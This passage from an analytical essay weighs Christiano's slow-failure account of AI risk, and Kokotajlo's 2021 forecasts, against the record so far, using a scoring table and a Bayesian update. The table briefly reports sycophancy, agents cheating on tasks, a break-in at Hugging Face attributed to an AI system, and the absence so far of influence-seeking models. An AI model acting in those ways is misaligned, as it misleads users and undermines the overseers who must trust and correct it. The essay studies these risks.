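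Slow-failure stories are mostly forecasts about society, and another forecaster's record suggests that these are harder to get right than forecasts about technology. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but write that those about social effects "were overall not directionally correct." Kokotajlo conceded the second point in a discussion with one of them.

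Kokotajlo expected developers to let models write notes to themselves before answering, and then to combine models into what he called bureaucracies, in which one AI calls on another and a third checks the work. Companies now build reasoning models and agents much this way. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong.

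His largest social prediction was a flood of AI propaganda. He imagined that people would sort themselves into separate online worlds, with one set of technology for Western liberals and another for conservatives. In an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says he basically got this wrong, but adds that the effect might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realizing it, or close to zero.

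Both are possible, but a forecast that may have come true invisibly can't count as a success. The forecast also matters for Part I, because Christiano expected AI to produce ever more convincing stories about where the world is going. So far that has happened much less visibly than Kokotajlo feared.

Not all of Kokotajlo's social forecasts were too dramatic. He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots by 2026, and thinks the real number is in the billions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can predict AI's social effects well even three to five years ahead. One forecaster's record is too small a sample to prove this, but if they are right, people should have less confidence both in Christiano's account of how institutions will decay and in any assurance that institutions will cope.

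### How much of the record passes

The table scores ten of Christiano's expectations:

| Christiano's expectation | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI widens the gap between what people measure and what they want | Sycophancy, cheating agents, but low cheating rates in some of the newest models | Neutral: both views fit |
| People notice and repair failures for a while | Yes, sometimes within days | Neutral: both views fit |
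| People get richer for a while | Yes, in most countries | Neutral: both views fit |
| Popular demands for reform are poorly aimed | Partly | Neutral: both views fit |
| A strong response waits for a clear warning | OpenAI slowed down only after the break-in | Neutral: both views fit |
| AI systems occasionally fail badly and openly | The break-in at Hugging Face | For |
| Training produces influence-seeking systems by default | No clear case in wide use | Against |
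| Countries that restrain AI fall behind | No major country has stopped | Untested |
| Repairs eventually stop working | Not so far, though cheats spread in Vaid's experiments | Untested |
| People lose control with no agreed moment of failure | Not so far | Untested |

Seven of the ten expectations have been tested, and only the one about open failures counts as support for Christiano's story. He was right about most of the seven, which is to his credit as a forecaster, but being right about what everyone expected doesn't show that the rest of his story is true.

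Suppose a reader gave the story a 20% chance before any of this happened. Looking back, the reader thinks an incident like the break-in had a 50% chance of happening by now if the story is true, and 25% if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the reader's belief to 33%. The reader also thinks the lack of any clear influence-seeker in wide use had a 60% chance under the story and 85% under the rival view, which lowers the reader's belief to about 26%.

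The result depends heavily on how surprising the break-in should have been. If careless testing under commercial pressure made such an incident 40% likely even on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the reader ends up at about 18%, slightly below where they started.
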